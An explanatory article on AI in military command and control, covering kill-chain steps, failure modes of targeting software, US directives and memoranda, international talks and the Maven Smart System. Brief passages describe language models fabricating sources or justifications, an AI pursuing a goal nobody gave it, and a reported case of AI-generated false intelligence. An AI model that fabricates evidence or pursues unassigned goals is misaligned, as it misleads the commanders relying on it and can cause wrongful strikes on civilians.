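# Artificial intelligence in military command, control and communications

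## Command, control and communications, and where AI enters them

Command and control (C2) is the authority, people, procedures and systems through which a commander directs forces. Communications are the radio, satellite and cable links that bring reports to the commander and take orders back to the units. The separate arrangement for nuclear forces is called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). By the end of the 1950s the US Air Force was using computers for this work in SAGE, an air-defence network that turned radar reports into a shared picture of the airspace. Over roughly the past decade armed forces have added machine-learning software, first to recognise objects in drone footage and more recently to write summaries and draft plans.

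Much of the public record concerns targeting, which means choosing what to attack and with what. *Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, classes targeting as a C2 activity. In October 2026 GAO published a review of AI at the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects in development, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). GAO surveyed officials from ten of the projects, and six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

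### One launcher, six steps

A commander may want to destroy a mobile missile launcher that has just driven out of a wood before its crew can fire or hide again. For targets that appear at short notice, US doctrine on "dynamic targeting" has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Department of Defense (2018) set them out in its joint targeting manual, the last edition open to the public. Officers call the sequence the kill chain, although *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, The Lightning Press' restatement of the doctrine, notes that the same steps apply to non-lethal means such as information operations. The wording grew out of a speech in October 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the Air Force, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything that moves on Earth. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage,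 Assess* (2000) recounts that "engage" and "assess" came later.

To find the launcher, a drone or satellite first records a strip of countryside. An image classifier, a model trained on labelled pictures, then draws a box around one shape and labels it "launcher", with a score of, say, 0.87. An analyst who would otherwise watch hours of empty road can look at the marked frames first.

To fix the target, analysts establish where and what it is. Fusion software helps them by working out whether the drone image, a burst of radio traffic from the same hillside and a ten-minute-old radar return all concern the same object. It also combines several rough positions into a better one. Positive identification is part of this step too, and Italy's reservation to NATO's (2022) targeting doctrine explicitly places it here.

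The launcher then drives off. Tracking software joins successive sightings into one path and estimates where the launcher is while trees hide it. If an ordinary lorry crosses that path at the wrong moment, the software can follow the lorry instead.

Most decisions are made in the "target" step. Staff weigh the launcher against other possible targets, match it with a weapon, estimate the danger to civilians, check the law and the rules of engagement, and seek approval from the officer with authority over the strike. Software can rank the targets, pair them with weapons and draft a course of action, which is a proposed plan for the commander. US forces used the Maven Smart System for this kind of work in the 2026 war against Iran (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

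A unit cannot engage until the order reaches it. If jamming has cut its usual radio link, routing software can look for another route, perhaps by satellite or through a neighbouring vehicle's radio, and can send the strike order ahead of routine traffic. After the strike, a classifier can compare a new image of the launcher with the earlier one. If the damage looks slight, the launcher goes back on the target list.

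A mistake at the start can go uncorrected through every later step. If a fuel tanker in the first image is mistaken for the intended target and nobody notices while fixing its position, the missile will hit the tanker even if the tracking, pairing and routing all work perfectly.

### How each kind of software goes wrong

An image classifier can miss launchers or label other things as launchers. When launchers are rare, even a low rate of false labels can make most alerts false. For example, a hypothetical classifier might recognise 95 launchers in 100 and mislabel one lorry in 100 as a launcher. In a district with 10 launchers and 5,000 lorries, it would flag nine or ten launchers and about 50 lorries, so roughly five alerts in six would be false. Performance also drops when the setting differs from the training data. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, from Georgetown University's Center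 for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists such shifts among the main limits of these tools, along with the scarcity of data about actual war and the distortions that deception introduces. A classifier trained only on images of launchers in desert may perform badly in snow or when shown a decoy.

Optimisation software searches through possible pairings of weapons and targets for the one that scores highest under a formula that people have written. In a simple version, the score is the value of a target multiplied by the chance of destroying it. Suppose a headquarters has one missile left. It rates the launcher at 10 points and a radar at 6, and it expects the missile to destroy the launcher half the time and the radar nine times in ten. The launcher scores 5 and the radar 5.4, so the software proposes the radar. Had someone rated the launcher at 11, it would have scored 5.5 and the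 software would have proposed it instead. The arithmetic is correct in both cases. This kind of software usually goes wrong because of what people put into it: an old position, a wrong stock count, a value that nobody questioned, or a formula that leaves out a harm, such as the danger to civilians near the radar.

Large language models, which are trained on text and produce text, can do a broader range of tasks. A specialist quoted in Good Morning America (2026) said that around 2019 a model could report that a drone image contained 20 people, whereas a current system can add that none of them were there yesterday, describe the vehicle and weapons beside them, and almost write the first draft of the intelligence report. Their typical error is a confident false statement that reads as smoothly as a true one. For example, a summary might mention a second source confirming the launcher when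 none exists. CSET warns that these models can also fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept a bad recommendation. It distinguishes predictions based on physical laws, such as where a missile will land, from predictions about people, such as what the launcher's crew will do next, for which there are no accurate models and little directly observed data.

An AI agent, usually built on a language model, carries out several steps and uses software tools to reach a goal. Given the launcher, an agent might search a database for earlier sightings, request another drone pass, run the pairing software and draft the order. Errors accumulate across these steps. If each of five steps is correct 95% of the time and the steps fail independently, the whole sequence is correct only about 77% of the time. The person who reviews the final draft may never see the step that failed. The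 Pentagon is nonetheless moving toward using agents. In June 2026 its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, announced an "interoperable network of AI agents" for commanders, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report syndicated on NDTV.

Fielded products mix these components, which makes mistakes harder to trace. An officer who reads "launcher, priority 1" on a screen may have no easy way to tell whether the label came from a classifier, the priority from a formula, and the accompanying explanation from a language model.

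### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The distinction depends on who selects the target, so a weapon can steer itself without being autonomous. Under the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a missile that homes in on a launcher picked by an officer is semi-autonomous. A drone with orders to search a valley and attack any launcher of a certain model would be autonomous. The directive allows the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon to select a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, but not a type of tank.

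That line can be unclear in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The definitions leave open whether the drones may now hunt for the tanks one by one, based on the original human choice.

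Public debate mostly uses different terms. With a human *in* the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves, which corresponds roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene, which the Pentagon calls "operator-supervised". With a human *out of* the loop, no person takes part in the engagement after activation. Weapons of this last kind predate the current wave of AI. Just Security counts the Israeli Harpy, which has been able to detect and attack radar emitters since the early 1990s, as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Its more recent example is the Russian V2U drone, though the claim about the V2U comes from Ukrainian intelligence.

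The same machine can fall at different points on this scale. Anduril, a US defence company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each engagement, which puts the human in the loop. The arrangement therefore depends on orders and settings as well as engineering, and a commander could in principle change it without new equipment.

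Even officers misread the rules. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, quotes a US colonel who said in 2021 that Pentagon policy required a human to authorise every engagement. CSIS said he was "simply wrong".

The Department of Defense directive does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. On a plain reading, it therefore excludes a decision-support program that ranks 200 targets and sends the list to an officer, even if the list largely determines what gets attacked. Agents make this gap more serious, because the autonomy may then be mostly in the network that plans the strike, with hardly any in the missile. The line between decision support and autonomous action may also move. According to NDTV, an unpublished revision of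 US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, treats human-initiated action as current practice and anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

### Why armed forces want it

The most obvious reason to use AI is that sensors collect more data than people can look at. GAO found that US operations centres still rely on what staff call "swivel chair" work, in which analysts read data from several systems on several displays and type them by hand into another system, partly because the formats and classification levels differ. If a naval aircraft detects the launcher and an army battery is in range, somebody may have to retype the coordinates before the battery can use them.

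The Pentagon's answer is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), a plan to connect sensors, weapons and decision-makers across all services and with allies. The plan began in 2019, and the Pentagon added "Combined" to the name in 2023 to bring in partner nations. CJADC2 is a concept that is supposed to guide many separate purchases. It has no single system or budget line, though the Pentagon asked for more than $1.4 billion for related activities in fiscal year 2025. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard the original slogan, "every sensor-to-every shooter", as unrealistic and unhelpful. By October 2024 the planners had settled on 12 functions that CJADC2 systems should perform, but GAO still found no framework for measuring progress. GAO also called excessive classification a serious obstacle, and no one it interviewed knew of anyone working on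 the problem. *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026), published in the US military magazine The Watch, still presents CJADC2 as a cornerstone of work with allies. These connections matter for AI because a fusion model cannot combine reports that never reach it.

Speed is the second attraction. US military thinking owes much to John Boyd, an Air Force officer who described combat decisions as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the "OODA loop"). Drinkall (2025) explains in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* that generations of doctrine have used the loop to teach that the side that completes it faster and more accurately tends to win. This is hard to dispute when the target is a launcher that will be gone in fifteen minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Iran war, said that AI tools let his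 staff sift vast amounts of data in seconds. His account does not establish whether the decisions were any better.

Stanley told a conference in March 2026 that Maven had replaced "eight or nine systems" with one. When software moves data between systems, a headquarters needs fewer staff to retype it, and a smaller headquarters is harder for an enemy to find and hit.

In a separate analysis of AI and escalation, CSET points out that commanders adopt these tools to reduce uncertainty, but using them creates a new uncertainty about whether the tools themselves are failing.

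### How a recommendation shapes the decision

*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2025), a review that covers Project Maven and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, acknowledges that greater speed and scale might bring strategic or even humanitarian advantages, but focuses on the risks in how people interact with the software. The officer in the earlier example still decides whether to approve the strike on the launcher, but a good deal has happened before that decision reaches them.

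The software's list already narrows the officer's choice. If the software made 200 detections and displays the top ten, the officer can reject any of the ten but cannot easily pick the eleventh. If it drafts three ways of striking the launcher, waiting for another drone pass may not appear as an option. Drinkall distinguishes tools that improve the picture of the battlefield from tools that propose courses of action and so alter the range of choices. Human staffs have always filtered what a commander sees, but a commander can ask a staff officer why an option was dropped. If the commander asks a language model, the reason it gives may be made up.

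The wording and layout of an alert also affect how people respond to it. The same alert could read "Launcher, 0.87", which encourages approval, or "Five in six alerts in this district have been lorries", which encourages a second look. Because people tend to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias, the designer of the screen can influence the outcome. Design can also counter this bias. Some targeting experts hope for software that automatically checks a proposed target against public maps and flags anomalies for a person to review, according to NDTV.

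A headquarters that uses software to produce more targets and to manage with fewer staff also has less time to check each target. By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day. That averages one roughly every four minutes. Many teams work in parallel, and staffs may prepare targets long before a war, so this average is not the time spent on each target. But the workload still grows with the number of targets. If a proper check takes half an hour, 340 targets need 170 hours of checking a day, or about 21 people checking full-time on eight-hour shifts. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval could become "a mere formality", which could happen without anyone ordering it.

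## What governments have ordered, and the rules on human judgment

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, set out its AI strategy in a six-page memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for defence contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes it as one of three coordinated memoranda from that day. The memorandum gives orders with deadlines, and it has a classified annex, so the public text may not include everything commanders have to do.

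### The memorandum of January 2026

Hegseth directs the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" warfighting force in every component. Staffs are to redesign their routines as if today's AI had existed when those routines were first created, rather than just add new software to them. In a headquarters that plans strikes, this could change who carries out each step of the kill chain, and whether a person carries out some steps at all.

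Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" are supposed to set the standard for everyone else:

| Project | Area | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology firms look for new ways of fighting with and against AI, test them and scale them up |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to the kill chain |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Faster AI-enabled simulation, tied closely to development and operations |
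| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turning technical intelligence into weapons within hours |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replacing static deterrence with "dynamic pressure" whose results analysts can interpret |
| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | Commercial AI models for three million personnel, at all classification levels |
| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | A method for building and deploying agents for office work |

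Agent Network, covered in a later section, comes closest to command itself. GenAI.mil has the largest intended audience. The Department of War lists Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok among GenAI.mil's models, at "Impact Level 5" and above, security levels that start with sensitive unclassified data.

Each project has one accountable leader, who reports progress every month. The project's intended users had to give a first demonstration within six months, by 9 July 2026. Every service, combatant command and agency also had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow the seven. The chief AI office ranks the additional projects by speed and impact.

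The data clauses address a problem described in the previous section, that incompatible formats and heavy classification kept reports apart. Hegseth put the burden of proof on whoever holds the data. Each component had 30 days to give the chief AI office a current catalogue of its data and interfaces at every classification level. The office may direct the release of any Pentagon data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. Anyone who refuses must justify the refusal within seven days to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can fix the problem or pass it to the deputy secretary. The under secretary is not neutral in these disputes because he oversees the chief AI office, which the deputy secretary had placed under him in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

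The same under secretary runs a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive any requirement that does not come from statute. This covers most of the Pentagon's detailed rules, because the Pentagon writes them itself. They include its directive on autonomous weapons, although that directive has its own waiver procedure and Hegseth does not mention it. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes rules on testing, certification, contracting and hiring. It also includes the authorization to operate, which an official normally signs to accept the security risk before a program may run on a military network. He tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war.

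He also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. If testers need eight weeks to find out how often a model misreads a certain kind of intelligence report, units that meet the deadline will have used the model for almost four weeks before they get the results.

The chief AI office must measure how much people use each system and how it affects the mission, and future funding is to depend mainly on those figures. Exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI face a budget review. Use is much easier to count than effect on a mission, so a command that wants to protect its budget has a reason to run the software whether or not it helps.

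In the last set of orders, Hegseth redefines "responsible AI" as models without ideological "tuning" or vendors' limits on lawful military use. His demand for contracts without such limits led to the dispute with the AI company Anthropic. He also tells the chief AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum. The unclassified text does not discuss human judgment over the use of force or the protection of civilians.

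### Speed against "imperfect alignment"

Hegseth's central judgment is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which AI researchers use to mean how closely a system's behaviour matches what its developers or users intend. A model is imperfectly aligned if, for example, it invents a second source for a target or pursues a goal nobody gave it.

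He argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that the side that learns faster will win. In his view, units should put tools in operators' hands, collect feedback within days and issue updates before the enemy can adapt. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

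This argument has some merit. If a ship's software does not recognise a new attack drone, each week spent testing the update is another week in which the drone may get through. Because data about real combat are scarce, as CSET noted, testing at home will also miss some faults that show up in the field.

But the balance depends on the tool. Waiting a month for tests makes sense if the tests would prevent more harm than the delay would cause. For an office assistant that summarises travel rules, both harms are small. For a program that proposes targets, a small fault can affect many targets. At the pace of the Iran war, about 340 targets a day, a fault that affects one target in 200 would affect roughly 50 in a month. Hegseth's sentence treats all of these tools the same way, before the harms have been compared for each one.

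The argument for speed relies on learning quickly from mistakes, but it is doubtful that the Pentagon is set up to notice them. In GAO's survey of ten AI projects, three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, KJZZ reported. If nobody monitors a tool in use, the Pentagon will not learn from the errors that early fielding brings. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, six principles from 2021 that include real-time monitoring. The division that teaches those tenets was authorized to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026. Most of the teams said they had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, but the survey relied on the teams' own answers.

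Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, think the errors have already begun and have asked for investigations of two reported cases, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. In one, a targeting platform allegedly relied on outdated map data before the strike at Minab in Iran (see the separate section below). In the other, US forces aborted an interdiction operation that may have been based on false intelligence generated by an AI model and circulated by Special Operations Command Pacific. The senators relied on press reports, and the material they released does not independently establish either failure.

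### How the orders spread

Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao signed the Navy's version, a seven-page "Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence", in July 2026. DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) describes it in detail. The strategy shares Hegseth's "AI-first" language, but staff had begun work on it more than a year earlier, before his memorandum. Cao based his argument on recent fighting, writing that naval forces had defeated hundreds of drones and missiles from Iran and its proxies in 2026 and were having to adapt faster than at any time in recent memory.

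The plan centres on a five-stage loop called the Bits2Effects Cycle. In the first stage, according to MeriTalk's *Navy Strategy Outlines Roadmap to Weaponize Data, AI*, the Navy collects data from sensors, weapons and platforms. It then moves the data to processing hubs, even where the enemy disrupts communications. In the third stage, software applies security markings and access rights, and in the fourth, engineers and operators analyse the data and use it to build tools. Finally, units receive an update, a tactic or an automated capability, and their experience with it feeds back into the first stage. The strategy's primary measure of success is "Mean Time to Effect", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that this time is measured from when the Navy captures new data.

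A destroyer might record the radar echo of an unfamiliar drone on a Monday. The recording reaches a hub on Tuesday, engineers retrain the recognition software by Friday, and the rest of the fleet has the update the following Monday. The time to effect is seven days, and the Navy wants to reduce the average over many such cases. A crew that meets the same drone a week later would benefit from an update that took seven days, but not from one that took thirty. Because the measure counts only time, an update that also caused the software to label some airliners as drones would still score seven days, so the Navy needs to measure accuracy as well.

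Cao wants an "AI War Council" by the end of 2026. It will set priorities and approve in advance wartime changes to data sharing, classification and AI deployment authority. The U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) says the service will also push decisions about risk "to the lowest level". This saves time, and the officer closest to a system may well know it best, but that officer also needs someone who can explain how the system fails. The Navy plans to double its qualified data and AI specialists by the last quarter of fiscal year 2029.

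Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 as a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the schedule that the founding team issued on 30 November. The team is to send guidance to the joint force by 4 December 2026, including an instruction that the services create career fields for robotics. It has until 31 December to confer with Congress about the command's powers over acquisition, and the Pentagon is to send President Donald Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. The headquarters is due to reach initial operational capability, when it can do part of its job, by 1 October 2027.

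A new unified combatant command requires legislation. If Congress does not pass it, Hegseth will probably delegate powers he already has, according to the memo. The command could then begin work with less authority than he announced. Its approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems and win the "cost exchange", meaning the enemy spends more on shooting down a drone than the drone cost.

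In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, but the office's work did not change. The Pentagon was following an order Trump signed on 29 September, which told agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) notes that under the order the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, so the name is not evidence that the office has a more capable kind of system.

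### Chinese and British official policy

China's armed forces have a similar ambition. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government said war was moving toward "informationized" forms and that "intelligentized" war was approaching. Informationized forces use networks to carry data between sensors, commanders and weapons. In intelligentized warfare, AI also takes over part of the judgment, both in planning and command and in unmanned weapons. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress in October 2022 to speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

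This doctrine is weak evidence of what works. The People's Liberation Army has not fought a major war since 1979, and outsiders learn about its AI mostly from military journals, parades and procurement notices. A procurement notice for targeting software shows that a Chinese unit wants it, but not whether any headquarters has a working version or how often officers overrule it.

China has supported a ban on a narrow class of autonomous weapons. Its 2022 working paper for the UN talks on such weapons called a system "unacceptable" if it meets all five criteria: it is lethal, runs without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and can evolve beyond what people expect. A drone with a working recall command would fall outside this category, as would any program that only recommends targets.

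The United Kingdom announced its Digital Targeting Web in 2025, with more than £1 billion in funding and delivery due in 2027. The idea resembles CJADC2. A ship or satellite might detect a threat, and the network would help commanders choose whether to respond with an aircraft, a drone or a cyber operation. In the Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, the web was still a commitment rather than a working system, so the funding and delivery date are little evidence of how well it will perform.

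British policy on human control is broader than the American directive in one respect, because the Ministry of Defence's 2024 rulebook on dependable AI applies to AI across defence and so can cover targeting software that is not itself a weapon. In 2022 the ministry also promised not to develop weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as open to interpretation as the American one.

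### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, whose categories of autonomy the previous section set out. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the Pentagon last rewrote the directive in January 2023.

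That wording does not require a human in the loop. US diplomats told the UN talks in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. They also distinguished judgment from manual control. A captain who switches on a ship's automatic guns against incoming missiles has exercised judgment by deciding that the threat is real and that no airliner is near. The captain could not rely on that kind of judgment for a weapon that would search a city for two days.

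Most of the directive's practical effect comes from its review procedure. Senior civilian officials and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and senior officials review it again before it enters service. Developers must show through realistic testing that the weapon works as intended, that it stays within the time and area the commander sets, and that operators can understand it and switch it off. The review does not cover semi-autonomous weapons or supervised systems that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast for a person to answer. The deputy secretary can waive the review when there is urgent military need.

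The directive does not cover decision-support software, and the weapons used on that software's advice are usually exempt from senior review too, because a missile counts as semi-autonomous once an officer has picked its target from the software's list. Nobody has to prove to senior officials that the software works, even if it found, identified and ranked the target and drafted the justification.

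The law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, among other rules, still apply to such a strike. The responsible-AI tenets also cover decision support, but Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, stressed that they come from a memo and are not a department instruction. In August 2026, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, approved a stricter rule, an instruction under which developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified and a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions (MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). The instruction governs how people write a targeting program, but it doesn't set how thoroughly an officer must check the targets that the program proposes.

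The targeting doctrine of April 2026 did not fill the gap, although it applies to targeting with or without an autonomous weapon. NDTV reports that the doctrine recognises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" in relying on AI alone and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply any. It also forecasts that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This forecast does not authorise any particular weapon.

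The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, requires Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. No revised text appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the 2023 version remains the one to rely on. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, but does not require it to tell the public.

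People in Washington disagree about what the revision should do. A week after Trump's order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a hasty rewrite could endanger American troops and their allies. He asked what would reduce those dangers if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited the judgment of commanders and operators. His concern counts against the argument that speed protects the force, because US troops are often nearest to a US weapon that goes wrong. Just Security favors keeping the directive's basic definitions and updating them. That would help with the drone swarm whose targets scatter before it arrives, but it would not by itself extend the directive to the program that picked the targets.

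### The replaced memorandum and the role of Congress

For about a year and a half, another US rule covered AI used for decision support. President Joe Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024, with a framework of prohibited and restricted uses. The framework barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. It also barred them from circulating intelligence reports based only on AI output without sufficient warning to readers. These rules applied whether or not a weapon was autonomous.

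Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinds Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the old memorandum outdated and says its "ideological mandates" burdened adoption. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the Washington civil-liberties group EPIC, accuses the administration of giving "lip service" to constitutional rights.

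In the new memorandum, Trump also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. He defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it. The three officials in GAO's survey who did not know whether anyone would monitor their projects therefore could not say whether those projects met this definition. Trump keeps commanders accountable for lawful use. He ordered standard testing methods within 120 days, and Hegseth's January text has nothing comparable.

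The problem is that the memorandum leaves most of the detail to later or classified documents. Officials had 90 days to write a new governance policy for AI in national security systems, and a classified annex was due by the same date. By its own terms, the memorandum also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. If a command ignores it, the remedy has to come from the executive branch or Congress.

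Congress has so far mostly asked for information. The authorization act for fiscal year 2025 requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of defence authorization legislation, amends the permanent body of law on the armed forces to require that Congress be notified of waivers under the directive. The requirement matters because a waiver is the quickest way around the directive's review. For fiscal year 2026, the armed services committees of both chambers proposed teams to assess and oversee AI models and provisions to bring in more commercial AI, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

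Some senators tried to go further in the next defence bill. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep authority over lethal force with people. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) records the committee's approval. The provision would bind the Pentagon only if both chambers passed it and the president signed it. A statutory rule would be more secure than a directive, because Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that are not in statute.

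### International rules

International humanitarian law already applies to every attack, whatever software helped to prepare it. It requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. The dispute is over whether states need additional rules for autonomous weapons and for military AI more generally. Diplomats have addressed those two subjects in separate processes.

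On military AI in general, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. This track is nonetheless the one that can take up decision support, because its first resolution, in 2024, asked the secretary-general to study military uses of AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. (Votes on AI in nuclear command belong to the section on NC3.)

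Support also fell for a second forum, the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the non-binding "Blueprint for Action" at the Seoul summit in 2024. At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the closing declaration. The United States and China did not endorse it.

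Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. Before the CCW's review conference opened in Geneva in November, a group of government experts had also agreed on possible elements of an instrument, but not on whether it should be binding (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

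The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal talks on a binding instrument, and around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. Early on 21 November, the parties gave the experts a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form.

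Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). She has a point, because the experts may now draft an instrument after mostly discussing one for more than ten years. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, regretted a missed opportunity. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but the experts now have until 2028 to develop the instrument, and any of the 128 parties can still block the result.

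Even a strong CCW treaty would probably not cover most decision-support software, because the talks, like the Pentagon's directive, concern weapons rather than the programs that recommend targets.

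## The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System combines intelligence on one digital map and helps staff choose targets and the weapons to strike them. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover the system because it recommends targets and is not itself a weapon. Palantir, a US data-analysis company, develops the software. All 11 US combatant commands use it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Each command is a headquarters that directs American forces in a region or for a function such as transport.

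### From drone video to a shared map

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work started Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. Cameron Stanley, who once led the project and now heads the Pentagon's AI office, said in March 2026 that people who watched screens for 16 hours a day got tired and missed things. The software was meant to direct them to footage worth checking. Google was the first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, as Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) recounts. Palantir took over and expanded the original idea into a much larger platform. US forces used it during the Kabul airlift in 2021 and to supply target coordinates to Ukraine in 2022.

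The name "Maven" now covers two overlapping things. Around 2022 the Pentagon began to divide the project, and much of the work went to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery. An official complained that Congress was holding up the transfer (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). Palantir said in 2024 that NGA's part had become a program of record, with its own line in the defence budget, in 2023. The Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that commanders see on their screens, did not yet have that status, although NGA administered it too.

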